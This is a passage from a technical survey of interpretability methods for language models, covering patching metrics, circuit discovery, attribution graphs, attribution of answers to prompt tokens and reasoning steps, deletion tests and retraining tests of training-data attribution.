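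The choice of prompts can also hide components. A component that raises the logit of every name does so equally on the clean and corrupted prompts above, so patching it has no effect under any score. To find it, the analyst would have to remove it, as in the table, or use a corrupted prompt that does not call for a name. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between a prompt about the leader Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden. Such patching can find components that distinguish the two people, but not those that make the model answer with a country.

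Probability also depends exponentially on the logits, which makes its changes hard to compare. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Logit difference avoids this problem but can produce false positives. The corrupted run strongly favours John, so a patch that only damages the model and makes its output more uniform also raises Mary's logit relative to John's. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each name's logit separately.

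### Direct logit attribution

Logit difference also allows a simpler calculation that needs no patching. Each component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and the model computes the logits from the final total. If $h_c$ is what component $c$ adds at the last position, and $w_v$ is the output matrix's row for token $v$, then

$$\text{logit}_{\text{Mary}} - \text{logit}_{\text{John}} = \sum_c (w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}}) \cdot h_c$$

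Each term is one component's direct contribution. The model rescales the total before computing the logits, so the equation holds only if the analyst treats the scaling factor as fixed. Log-probability does not split into separate component terms, because its normalising term depends on all the components at once.

Direct logit attribution misses components that affect the output through other components. In GPT-2 small, one early head is active at the second occurrence of the repeated name and writes information about the repetition that later heads use. This affects the answer, but direct logit attribution doesn't count it because the method sums only what components write at the last position. Patching can detect such a head because changing its output also changes what later layers compute.

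### Logit difference or KL divergence

The early evidence on metrics comes mainly from GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. Researchers had already mapped its circuit for the indirect-object task by hand and found that it contained 26 heads. Two of these were negative heads, which lower the logit of the correct name.

Zhang and Nanda patched each head on 500 prompts and counted it as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping names, they detected both negative heads with logit difference and KL divergence but only one with probability, likely because probability cannot fall below zero. If the corrupted run gives Mary a probability of 0.03, a harmful head can lower it by at most 3 percentage points, while a helpful one could raise it by up to 97. When they used random noise instead of swapping names, they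 detected both heads with probability too, so the result depended on the corruption as well as the metric.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, viewed logit difference less favourably. Their algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output through the connections between components (edges). It replaces the activation on each edge with a corrupted one and deletes the edge if this worsens the score by less than a chosen threshold. They compared the results with hand-mapped circuits using AUC, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also tested HISP, which ranks components by the size of a gradient. The task score is the logit difference for the indirect-object and Docstring tasks, and a difference in probabilities for Greater-Than.

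| Task | ACDC, KL divergence | ACDC, task score | HISP, KL divergence | HISP, task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.693 | 0.706 |
| Docstring (completing code comments) | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.805 | 0.821 |

With ACDC, KL divergence worked much better than the task score on two tasks and about equally well on the third. With HISP, the task score worked slightly better on all three. The advantage of KL divergence therefore seems to come from how ACDC uses the score. When ACDC is set to keep the logit difference high, it deletes any edge whose removal raises the logit difference, including edges of the negative heads. The resulting circuits could reach a logit difference above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model. HISP uses the absolute size of the gradient, so a component that lowers the score can still rank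 highly.

This also explains an apparent contradiction between the two papers. Zhang and Nanda, who looked at effects of either sign, found both negative heads using logit difference, but ACDC did not recover them with logit difference at any threshold. With KL divergence, ACDC recovered them only at a very low threshold, along with many heads outside the known circuit. Conmy and colleagues also tried using ACDC to match the model's logit difference instead of maximising it, but found the results unstable.

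Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-mapped circuits are an imperfect standard. ACDC's low score with logit difference is more striking because the researchers who mapped the indirect-object circuit had used a version of that metric themselves.

Conmy and colleagues called KL divergence the least flawed metric they tried. A year later, Heimersheim, who had also worked on that paper, wrote with Nanda that they trusted logit difference the most when metrics disagreed. KL divergence penalises any departure from the original model's output, so it suits testing whether a reduced circuit reproduces that output in full, whereas logit difference isolates one choice and is useful for finding out how the model makes it. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, since doing so takes little computation compared with running the model.

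### Later tests of the two metrics

More recent work suggests that the choice between these two metrics often matters less than the 2023 results implied. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) repeated its experiments with KL divergence and found no qualitative difference from its main results, which used differences in logits or probabilities. It left KL divergence out of the main text because rounding sometimes turned very small probabilities into exact zeros, for example in Pythia-160M, which made the divergence infinite.

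Rounding also affects small KL scores. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) compared the scores from a standard circuit-discovery library with more precise calculations from the same logits. The errors were concentrated in scores below about 0.000001. These errors changed which minor edges passed a threshold but hardly changed the ranking of the largest edges. Rounding affected GPT-2 medium more than smaller models because its typical edge score was lower. ACDC found the negative heads at a threshold of about 0.004, far above this range, so rounding is unlikely to explain that result.

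Other choices can change a circuit's apparent quality even when the metric stays the same. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-evaluated the indirect-object circuit and found that its score depended on whether the researchers disabled whole components or individual edges outside it, and on whether they replaced activations with averages or with values from other prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that keeping all of a component's outgoing connections can make a circuit look better than it is, because the component can then act through connections the method never identified.

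Most of these tests used GPT-2 or similarly small models on tasks where one token gives the answer, so they provide little evidence about which metric would work best for a long response from a current model.

### Scoring only the first token

Circuit researchers have largely avoided long responses. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes all existing circuit-discovery methods as limited to single-token outputs, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines the score for a task as a function of the model's next-token logits. When an answer has several tokens, the analyst can apply such a score to the first token and treat the result as representing the whole answer.

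Scoring only the first token works if that token identifies the answer, but fails if the right and wrong answers begin with the same token. For "New York" and "New Orleans", the first-token logit difference is the logit of "New" minus itself, so every component scores zero. A component can still raise the log-probability of "New", but this doesn't show whether it favours New York, New Orleans or another name, such as New Zealand.

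An opening quotation mark or bold marker has the same problem, because it could come before almost any answer. An article such as "the" is barely more informative. The choice between "a" and "an" can carry some information about the next word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that some Qwen-3 models have internal features for a planned word that also influence the text before it, although planning several tokens ahead was rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model. A component that raises the score of "an" could therefore be helping to produce "an engineer", but it could equally be helping to produce any other word that begins with a vowel sound.

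One remedy is to put the uninformative tokens in the prompt. The Greater-Than task does this with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", so the model only has to supply the last two digits. *IBCircuit* scores the total probability of endings above 41 minus the total probability of the rest. Like the set of refusal openings in an earlier section, this score counts every acceptable answer. But if the analyst supplies "New" and compares "York" with "Orleans", the result cannot show which components led the model to begin its answer with "New".

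The analyst could instead supply the whole answer and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. A patch's effect on this total is the sum of its effects on the individual tokens, as was true of a document's influence. The score is easy to compute, but the circuit is harder to describe because a component can act at every position in the answer and affect each later token differently.

### Root tokens in attribution graphs

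Attribution graphs trace the path from the prompt to an output in more detail. The usual method replaces each multilayer perceptron layer with a transcoder, a network that approximates the layer's output using a few active features. The method then holds the attention patterns and normalisation fixed, so the remaining calculation is linear. An analyst can work backwards from a chosen output, called the root, to find how much each feature contributed to it, directly or through other features.

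Three studies from 2026 choose this root differently. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* uses the logit of one fixed target token. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) uses the sum of the five highest logits and traces it to individual neurons instead of transcoder features. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues) uses up to five tokens, chosen to cover at least 80% of the probability.

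These rules can give quite different roots. When Arora and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. An 80% rule would select only that token. The top-five rule would add four tokens, which together have at most 3.5% of the probability but count as much as "Austin" in the sum.

A sum of logits can also miss components that a logit difference would detect. If Mary and John are both roots, a component that raises both logits by 1 adds 2 to the sum but doesn't change the difference. A component that raises Mary's logit by 1 and lowers John's by 1 changes the difference by 2 but adds nothing to the sum. Arora and colleagues record each neuron's effect on the five logits separately, but only after discarding neurons that contribute too little to the sum. They could therefore discard a neuron that helps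 the model choose between two leading candidates.

In a practical test, their root still identified components that affected the whole reply. The test used a prompt from a hurried user who has five pills left and cannot remember which to take next. For 150 variations of the prompt, they traced the output just before the first word of the reply. They then altered groups of neurons and had another model judge 50 complete replies. Without changes, 28% of the replies gave harmful medical advice. Switching off a group associated with the word "pills" raised this to 88%, and doubling the activity of a group associated with "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. The changes also did some general damage, since the share of incoherent replies rose from 5% to 21% with the first change and to 13% with the second.

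### When the root decides the finding

Mao and colleagues traced three operations in a system that gives a language model a long-term memory: extracting a fact from a conversation, deciding how to update the memory, and answering a question from it. They ended each prompt with the start of a structured JSON output, so the next token would be part of the content. They also discarded prompts for which the model's most likely next token was still a quotation mark or brace. This avoids tracing punctuation but leaves out cases where the model would have produced a formatting token first.

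In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, Mao and colleagues switched off the ten main features for each memory operation and measured the change in the target token's probability. They compared this with the change from switching off random features. The two changes differed by 0.26 for the update decision, but by only 0.004 for extraction and 0.012 for answering, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The differences for extraction and answering became clear at 4 billion parameters. They concluded that small models can direct memory operations before they can reliably extract or use the facts.

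The choice of scored tokens is another possible explanation. The update decision is one of four words, such as ADD or DELETE, so its first token nearly determines the decision. The extraction prompt ends with "User", and the next token is typically a verb. For the fact "User is planning a trip to Hawaii", the root covers the start of "is planning" but not "Hawaii". A model could have a circuit for extracting the destination, and attribution from this root would miss it.

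Results from a second memory system, A-MEM, give this explanation some support. Its extraction prompt leads directly to a list of keywords, and Mao and colleagues found a sizeable effect with it even in the smallest model. They therefore limit their conclusion to the first system and suggest that constraints on the output help determine when a circuit becomes detectable. The two systems' instructions also differ, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the choice of root.

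The root can also be a probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from the model's activations. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, built two graphs for each prompt, one from the next token's logit and one from a probe. Using a probe this way is similar to using an internal direction to trace training data, as described in the previous section. If a news-style sentence quotes a toxic message, the next word might be the harmless "removed", and that word's logit does not explain how the model recognised the toxicity.

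In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features found only in the probe's graph lowered the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those found only in the token's graph left the score at 101.8 and changed the token every time. The second result is less surprising, since these features were selected for their contribution to that token. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next token in 25% of cases. Still, the experiment shows that tracing from different roots for the same prompt can identify features with different causal effects.

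### Comparing positions in the same response

No published study appears to have compared the circuit for a refusal's first token with the circuit for a later one. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) used attention at the first generated token to identify attention heads involved in refusal. Disabling these heads weakened an internal measure of refusal more than disabling random heads did, but this does not show whether the same heads matter for the rest of the reply.

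The closest evidence comes from *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), which read off the model's leading prediction after each layer for factual answers. Single-token answers first appeared at about layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama-3-8B. In both models, the first token of a longer answer did not appear until about layer 25, while its later tokens appeared at earlier layers. Different positions in one answer therefore seem to need different amounts of processing. The study did not alter any components, so it does not show whether different components were responsible.

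An analyst could compare two scored tokens in a refusal by supplying "I cannot help with that" as the response and patching each head in turn. The first score would compare "I" with the start of a compliant answer, and the second would compare "cannot" with "can". Each patch would have to cover the same prompt positions for both scores, because a head could otherwise affect "cannot" by changing how the model processes "I". If the same heads ranked highest on both scores, the first token would be a reasonable stand-in for the refusal. If not, a circuit found by scoring "I" might explain only how the model begins its reply.

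## Which prompt tokens and reasoning steps appear responsible

A language model's output also depends on the prompt and, for later tokens, on the reasoning it has already generated. To trace an output to parts of this text, an analyst can delete or mask a passage, rerun the model on the same response, and measure how far the score of the chosen output tokens falls. This requires no retraining, but it takes one run per passage.

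Faster methods approximate the effect. Integrated gradients moves the input in small steps from a blank baseline to the real text, averages the gradient of the score along the way, and multiplies this average by the total change in each token's embedding. Other methods follow attention weights, or the vectors that attention moves between positions. With any of these methods, the analyst has to decide whether to explain the answer alone or the reasoning as well.

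### How reasoning absorbs the credit

If the analyst scores only the final answer, most of the credit tends to go to the reasoning just before it. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to follow a value through variable assignments scattered across a long text. The reasoning trace's share of the credit rose from about 80% to over 90% as the trace grew. The recovery rate, the share of relevant prompt tokens ranked in the top 10%, fell from 26% to below 10% when the model reasoned before answering. These figures come from a single example, but the pattern is unsurprising because an answer-only score treats the trace as fixed input.

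A word problem shows how the choice of scored output tokens can change a ranking. The prompt is "Each crate holds 7 jars. How many jars are in 3 crates? Start each step with a dash." The model writes the step "- 3 * 7 = 21" and then answers 21. Suppose 0.90 of the answer's credit goes to the step and the rest directly to the prompt.

| Prompt passage | Direct share of the answer's credit | Share of the step's credit | Indirect share (0.90 × step share) | Total |
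|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each crate holds 7 jars | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.45 | **0.47** |
| How many jars are in 3 crates? | **0.08** | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Start each step with a dash | 0 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The question has a larger direct share than the fact but a smaller total. Discarding the step's 0.90 and rescaling the rest, as Pan and colleagues do for the methods they compare with their own, would not correct the order, because the question would get 0.80 and the fact 0.20. If the direct shares had been in the same order as the totals, the ranking would have been right despite the credit the step absorbed.

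Multiplying shares gives the instruction about dashes 0.18, although the dash has no bearing on the number 21. This happens because the calculation treats the step as one unit and doesn't separate out the part that affected the answer. If the analyst divided the step into tokens, the instruction would be credited mostly for the dash and the answer would be attributed mostly to "21", so the product would be close to zero.

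### Passing credit back through the trace

Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, makes this calculation with the model's internal vectors. In each layer, the vector at a position is a sum of contributions from different sources. FlashTrace scores a source token by how much the target vector shrinks without its contribution:

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert Y\rVert_1 - \lVert Y-Z\rVert_1\bigr)$$

$Y$ is the sum of the vectors at all target positions, $Z$ is the sum of what the source token adds to them, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Summing first lets the method treat a long span as one target. The first pass explains the answer. The second explains the trace, with each token weighted by the credit it received in the first pass. If $\rho$ is the trace's share of the credit after the first pass, the final scores for the prompt are

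$$w_{\text{final}} = w^{(0)} + \rho\, w^{(1)}$$

where $w^{(0)}$ and $w^{(1)}$ are the prompt's scores in the two passes. For the fact about crates, this gives 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.47. Pan and colleagues note that the scores measure how much information a token contributes, not its causal effect on the output.

FlashTrace explained a 5,000-token span in under 20 seconds, while the fastest alternative took over 38 minutes. On four variable-tracking tasks, it recovered 51% to 76% of the relevant tokens, and no other method recovered more than 25%.

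An experiment by Pan and colleagues casts doubt on whether passing credit back explains this advantage. They ran FlashTrace with and without the second pass on MoreHopQA, a set of questions that require several steps. Their deletion test masks the highest-ranked tokens and measures how quickly the response becomes less likely. The score, where lower is better, was 0.128 with the second pass and 0.127 without it.

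The other result comes from *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the variable-tracking tests but ranked only the input tokens in the passage containing the assignments. Pan and colleagues had ranked every input token. On the task with three parallel chains of assignments, the recovery rate of Information Flow Routes (IFR), which does not pass credit back through the trace, rose from 14% in the original test to 81%. FlashTrace's rate rose from 70% to 72%. Other parts of the prompt, such as the question, had probably taken the top places in IFR's original ranking. If so, much of the original gap between the two methods had little to do with reasoning absorbing credit.

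Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, add up credit along every path through the trace. Their graph connects pieces of text, unlike the graphs of internal features in the previous section. For each generated sentence, any existing method supplies scores for all the earlier sentences. Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1. These shares form a matrix $A$, and the total influence over paths of every length is

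$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum has finitely many terms because each path runs only from earlier to later text.

The test used mathematics word problems padded with irrelevant sentences. A relevant sentence counted as covered if it received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. For Qwen3-8B, following paths raised coverage from 0.23 to 0.43 when the underlying scores came from masking sentences. With integrated gradients, coverage was 0.58 with or without paths, higher than masking reached even with them.

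Rescaling also forces the prompt's scores for each generated sentence to add up to 1, even if the prompt explains little. For example, a model naming the capital of France relies mainly on what it learned in training, but the graph would still divide all the credit among the words of the question.

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sums credit over paths in models that process images. Its method, VTRACE, multiplies a path's credit by an extra factor for each link. In one example, an officer's cap was important visual evidence for the answer, and its influence ran through words in the trace such as "wearing" and "badge". The patch showing the cap ranked 164th of 176 by direct credit and 51st by its strongest path. It rose to 2nd when all paths were added up, because many weak paths together carried more credit than any single one.

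Across six visual reasoning benchmarks, removing the sum over paths worsened VTRACE's average deletion score from 0.187 to 0.273. This effect was much larger than in FlashTrace's test, although the two methods start from different direct scores and the models take different kinds of input. VTRACE can also compare targets with little extra computation, because it computes the credit between every pair of tokens once and can reuse the result for any scored span. Switching from one span to all generated tokens raised the median runtime only from 0.24 to 0.26 seconds.

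### Scoring the trace and answer together

A fact that matters only through the trace has a direct effect on the trace's tokens. An analyst can therefore detect it by scoring the trace and answer together, without multiplying shares along paths. DeltaTrace, the method that Liang and colleagues propose, does this by comparing two runs on the same response. One uses the original prompt $x_1$. The other uses a prompt $x_0$ in which end-of-sequence markers replace all the tokens under study. If $F$ is the total log-probability of the scored tokens, each prompt token $i$ receives a signed contribution $A_i$ such that

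$$\sum_i A_i = F(x_1) - F(x_0)$$

Ordinary gradients do not guarantee this, because they describe very small changes and masking a passage is a large one. DeltaTrace instead divides the actual change in each operation's output by the change in its input. When an operation multiplies two changing quantities, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally. For example, if an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3, the product rises by 1.6, from 0.2 to 1.8. DeltaTrace assigns 0.8 to each.

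DeltaTrace therefore also accounts for all of a large drop in a confident token's log-probability. A gradient would badly underestimate that drop, as an earlier section showed.

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on Qwen3-8B with the 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues released. In six tasks that hide facts in a long text, it recovered 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant tokens than FlashTrace. It had the best deletion score of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. On mathematics problems, its score was 0.232, compared with 0.349 for FlashTrace.

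Scoring the whole response also credits tokens for their effect on the wording and layout of the trace. In the crate problem, the dash instruction could receive a large contribution because it makes the first dash more likely. DeltaTrace can score any part of the response, so the analyst has to choose which part. Liang and colleagues scored the whole response for the hidden-fact tasks but only the answer when measuring recovery on variable tracking.

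### Scoring each step against earlier text

Another option is to score each step separately. AttriCoT, the method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divides the prompt and response into units such as sentences. It removes one unit at a time and measures the average token log-probability of each later unit. A linear model then estimates how much each earlier unit raises the score of each later one. If the analyst removes each unit once and adds no penalty to the regression, each estimate equals the drop in the later unit's score when the earlier unit is removed.

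The method needs few runs because each one measures the effects on all later units. With 10 units in the prompt and 30 in the response, 41 runs, including one on the original text, produce 735 pairwise scores. In the crate problem, these would probably show strong links from the fact to the multiplication and from the multiplication to the answer, but almost no direct link from the fact to the answer. The analyst can see this chain without choosing a target in advance. Giving the fact a single score would still require a rule for combining the links.

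The paper tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models and five datasets. On GSM8K, AttriCoT did up to 15–30% better than an earlier method that masks sentences, and up to 70–165% better than asking a model which steps mattered. The researchers measured the area under a curve that tracks the model's behaviour as they perturb units in order of importance.

Removing one unit at a time can miss a cause that appears twice. If a trace states "3 * 7 = 21" and later repeats the 21, removing either one leaves the other in place, so both may appear unimportant. An AttriCoT variant also removes random pairs, which can reveal that removing both matters. But its linear model adds up separate effects, so it cannot represent that either statement alone is enough.

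Wang, Liu and Ren (2026) similarly object in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* that removing an early segment of a trace may barely change the answer, because the later segments built on it remain. The researchers therefore use integrated gradients to score each trace token's effect on the final answer. If every token starts from a blank baseline, this method measures the effect of early segments while later ones are also partly missing. But the model never writes a different continuation, so the method still misses an early segment's effect on which later steps the model wrote.

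Wang and colleagues use the scores to choose training data. For a segment with $N$ tokens and token scores $s_1, \dots, s_N$, they compute

$$\text{strength} = \frac{\sum_n |s_n|}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \text{consistency} = \frac{\left|\sum_n s_n\right|}{\sum_n |s_n|}$$

A segment with token scores of 0.3, -0.2 and 0.1 has a strength of 0.35 and a consistency of 0.33. Wang and colleagues selected the strongest segments until these accounted for 70% of the total strength, then excluded those with a consistency above 0.8. In traces from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, they kept about 33% of the segments and 45% of the tokens. During fine-tuning, they left the other trace tokens in the text but gave them zero weight in the loss. Compared with training on every trace token, this raised accuracy by up to a relative 4.7% and shortened responses by up to 18%.

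The result supports using the selected segments as a training mask, but it does not show that they caused the original answer. A segment whose tokens all strongly favour the right answer has a consistency of 1, so the method excludes it. Wang and colleagues argue that such segments often contain shallow explanation and that mixed scores indicate reflection. Their argument concerns what a model should learn, and an excluded segment may still have had the largest effect on the original answer.

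### Tracing a claim through a conversation

The absorption problem also occurs in conversations where a model summarises earlier messages or uses tools. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline assistant that tells a customer to expect a full refund from travel insurance. The claim was based on an earlier eligibility decision, which combined the customer's health reason with an insurance field in a booking record. Single-pass attribution gave its highest score to a message that confirmed the cancellation but did not mention insurance.

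Tokengeist measures how much each earlier message influenced the claim and keeps up to three. It repeats this for each selected assistant message and stops when it reaches a user message or system instruction. If it reaches a tool's output, it continues from the message that called the tool. After the first step, however, it scores the whole text of each selected message. If the message about eligibility had also discussed baggage, the search could also follow the sources of the baggage information. FlashTrace reduces this problem by weighting the tokens in its second pass.

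Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 claims from 685 conversations, with reference graphs that link each claim to its sources. They scored methods by edge F1, which combines the share of predicted links that are correct with the share of reference links found. For claims that depend on a chain of messages, single-pass methods scored under 35%, while Tokengeist reached 70%.

Following tool outputs to the calls that produced them accounts for a third to half of the overall improvement in Edge F1. But on the airline and retail conversations, this rule raised the share of original sources found by at most 4 percentage points, while the full search raised it by 33 to 71 points.

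These results show that repeated tracing recovers where information came from, but the evidence that it identifies causes is weaker. Repeated tracing raised the share of original sources found in those conversations from 40% to 77% even with a scorer that only compares the meaning of texts and has no access to the model's calculations. Language models produced the reference graphs, and humans checked samples of them. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure agreement with these annotations rather than with the model's internal causes.

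### How deletion tests depend on the scored tokens

Many texts have no annotated evidence, so researchers often rely on deletion tests. FlashTrace's test masks another 5% of the prompt at each of 20 steps, starting with the highest-ranked tokens. RISE, the deletion score reported above for FlashTrace, VTRACE and DeltaTrace, is the average remaining probability of the response:

$$\text{RISE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x^{(k)}\bigr)$$

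Here $x^{(k)}$ is the prompt after step $k$, and $f$ is the probability of the scored tokens, sometimes rescaled. A low score means the response quickly became unlikely. The researcher must choose which output tokens to score when computing $f$, just as in the attribution itself. The table gives invented results for masking one passage of the crate prompt. Each fixed-text probability is shown as a fraction of its original value.

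| Masked passage | Trace and answer, text fixed | Answer, trace fixed | Chance of answering 21 with a new trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each crate holds 7 jars | 0.10 | **0.99** | **0.02** |
| Start each step with a dash | **0.01** | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the test scores the fixed trace and answer together, a method that ranks the dash instruction first does better, because removing that instruction makes the first dash very unlikely. Removing the instruction or the fact barely changes the score of the answer alone, since the fixed trace already contains 21. Measuring how much the answer depended on the fact requires letting the model write a new trace.

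The published comparisons have this problem to different degrees. Pan and colleagues used the comparison methods to explain the answer alone, but their deletion test scored the trace and answer together. Those methods could therefore do worse on the test even if they ranked the prompt correctly for the answer. In a test on generated code, FlashTrace explained the full code and scored 0.013, while the comparison methods explained only the final line and scored 0.71.

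DeltaTrace matches its test especially closely because both concern how replacing prompt tokens with end-of-sequence markers changes the probability of the full response. The low scores are good evidence that DeltaTrace estimates this effect accurately, but they do not show that it finds the text that determined the answer.

The match does not guarantee a better score, as three tasks in the paper show. Each task hides facts in a long text and asks for two, four or eight of them. The table compares the share of relevant tokens in the top 10% with the deletion score. FlashTrace used three backward passes through the trace for the share of relevant tokens and one for the deletion score.

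| Facts requested | Evidence found, FlashTrace | Evidence found, DeltaTrace | RISE, FlashTrace | RISE, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | **67%** | **0.068** | 0.072 |
| 4 | 40% | **47%** | **0.113** | 0.145 |
| 8 | 8% | **14%** | **0.352** | 0.429 |

DeltaTrace found more of the evidence on all three tasks but had worse deletion scores. One possible reason is that its contributions add up to the effect of masking everything at once, while the test masks a little at a time. The effects of these two kinds of masking can differ when several passages support the same part of the response. Deletion scores and evidence coverage also disagreed in Walker and Ewetz's results. On the mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B, following paths improved the deletion score of integrated gradients from 0.204 to 0.196 but did not improve its coverage of the relevant sentences.

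An analyst could test which passages determined the answer by masking each one, sampling new responses and counting how often the answer changes. The AttriCoT paper avoids resampling because it takes much more computation, but the analyst would need it only for passages on which two methods disagree. Wang and colleagues used 32 samples to estimate a model's confidence in an answer. With 32 samples per passage, checking ten such passages would take 320 responses, plus 32 for the original prompt.

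## Testing an attribution by retraining

The documents that an attribution method ranks highest usually look relevant because they share words, subject or layout with the scored tokens. A plausible explanation of how these documents could have helped does not show that the model would have answered differently without them. On FTRACE-TREX, for instance, Yu, Wang and colleagues removed every example annotated as stating a tested fact, and accuracy fell by only 9 points.

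A retraining test checks the claim directly. The analyst removes the top-ranked data, trains the model again and measures whether the behaviour changes.

### Designing the test

To compare two token masks, the analyst ranks the same training examples under each, using the same attribution method and normalisation. The analyst then removes the same number of examples from the top of each ranking and trains new models on what remains. If long documents rank higher under one mask, the analyst should also match the number of tokens removed.

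Retraining tests should measure the behaviour itself, such as how often the model answers 21 after writing its own working. Comparing masks by a scored log-probability would be unfair because it would favour the mask used to compute that score. In the earlier example, removing document A would lower the whole-response score more, while removing document B would lower the answer-only score more. Measuring a loss is still useful for checking the accuracy of an estimate. For example, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* retrains GPT-2 and reports perplexity.

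Let $B_s(S)$ be the rate of the behaviour after training with random seed $s$ on all the data except the set $S$. Over $K$ seeds, the average effect of removing $S$ is

$$\Delta(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{s=1}^{K}\bigl[B_s(\varnothing) - B_s(S)\bigr]$$

The baseline $B_s(\varnothing)$ comes from models retrained on all the data, because retraining alone can change the behaviour. Using the same initial parameters and data order for both terms removes some noise. *LoRIF* (2026) does this to measure the effects of single examples. For each of 50 seeds, it trains one model on all the data and 50 models that each omit one example, for a total of 2,550 runs. Removing a large group usually has a bigger effect, so measuring it takes fewer runs.

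The test also needs two controls. The first is removing random examples, since training on less data can weaken a behaviour regardless of which examples are removed. The second is removing the examples with the largest gradients. This ranking ignores the query, but it rivalled targeted methods in Nautiyal's trigger-word experiments. If removing these examples weakens the behaviour as much as removing the ones ranked highest using a mask, the test gives no evidence that the mask's ranking is specific to the behaviour.

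Two masks, two controls and a full-data baseline, each with five seeds, require 25 training runs for one removal size. Before retraining, the analyst can check how much the two selections overlap, because retraining cannot distinguish between masks that select nearly the same examples. Masks that rank examples differently could still lead to similar outcomes, as some attribution methods appear to do. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods and found low agreement between rankings based on different kinds of information, such as gradients and word overlap. Yet earlier studies had found that such methods performed similarly in practical tasks.

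### Ruis and colleagues' removal experiment

Ruis and colleagues used retraining to check whether loss could stand in for accuracy, as they had assumed. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on two reading-comprehension datasets, DROP and RACE. For each dataset, they ranked the training examples by influence on 50 validation questions, removed the highest-ranked examples and fine-tuned the original model again with five seeds. The table shows accuracy on the same 50 questions after they removed a quarter of the training data.

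| Examples removed | DROP | RACE |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 57% | 81% |
| Highest gradient similarity | 43% | 79% |
| Highest EK-FAC influence | **38%** | **74%** |

Removing examples selected by EK-FAC lowered accuracy more than removing random examples at every size tested, although some of the differences on RACE met only a lenient standard of significance. EK-FAC's advantage over gradient similarity was smaller, and on DROP it disappeared when 1,000 examples were removed. The experiment did not include a ranking by gradient size alone.

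The score covered the full completion, but a DROP answer is often one or a few words long and a RACE answer is a single token that names an option, so whole-response and answer-only scores are almost the same in this experiment. The experiment supports using the loss as a stand-in for accuracy on short answers. It does not validate the choice of scored tokens in the main study, where the score also covered a reasoning trace. The experiment also tested fine-tuning data instead of pretraining data.

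Ruis and colleagues also note that removing hundreds of documents together can have effects that the scores for single documents do not include. It is also hard to predict how many documents must be removed before an answer changes from right to wrong. A failed removal test would therefore not prove that the individual scores were wrong.

### Checking rankings against a known source

Sindlinger and colleagues reversed the procedure in November 2026. They first removed all the data they believed taught a property, retrained to confirm that the model learned it less well, and then tested whether influence functions could find the removed data. Their models used the GPT-2 architecture and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The properties were four grammatical patterns and a set of facts about pairs of entities, such as Warsaw and Poland.

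For each pattern, the researchers used an automatic parser to find and remove the relevant sentences. For each fact, they removed every sentence that mentioned both entities, and for less common entities they also removed sentences that mentioned only one. The last column below shows the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that came from the removed data, using the best result of three attribution methods. It covers only queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

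| Property | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, filtered data | Removed data in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 98.1% | 91.3% | up to 86% |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative context ("anymore") | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns ("himself") | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
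| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | 18.8% | 15.1% | up to 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | up to 26% |

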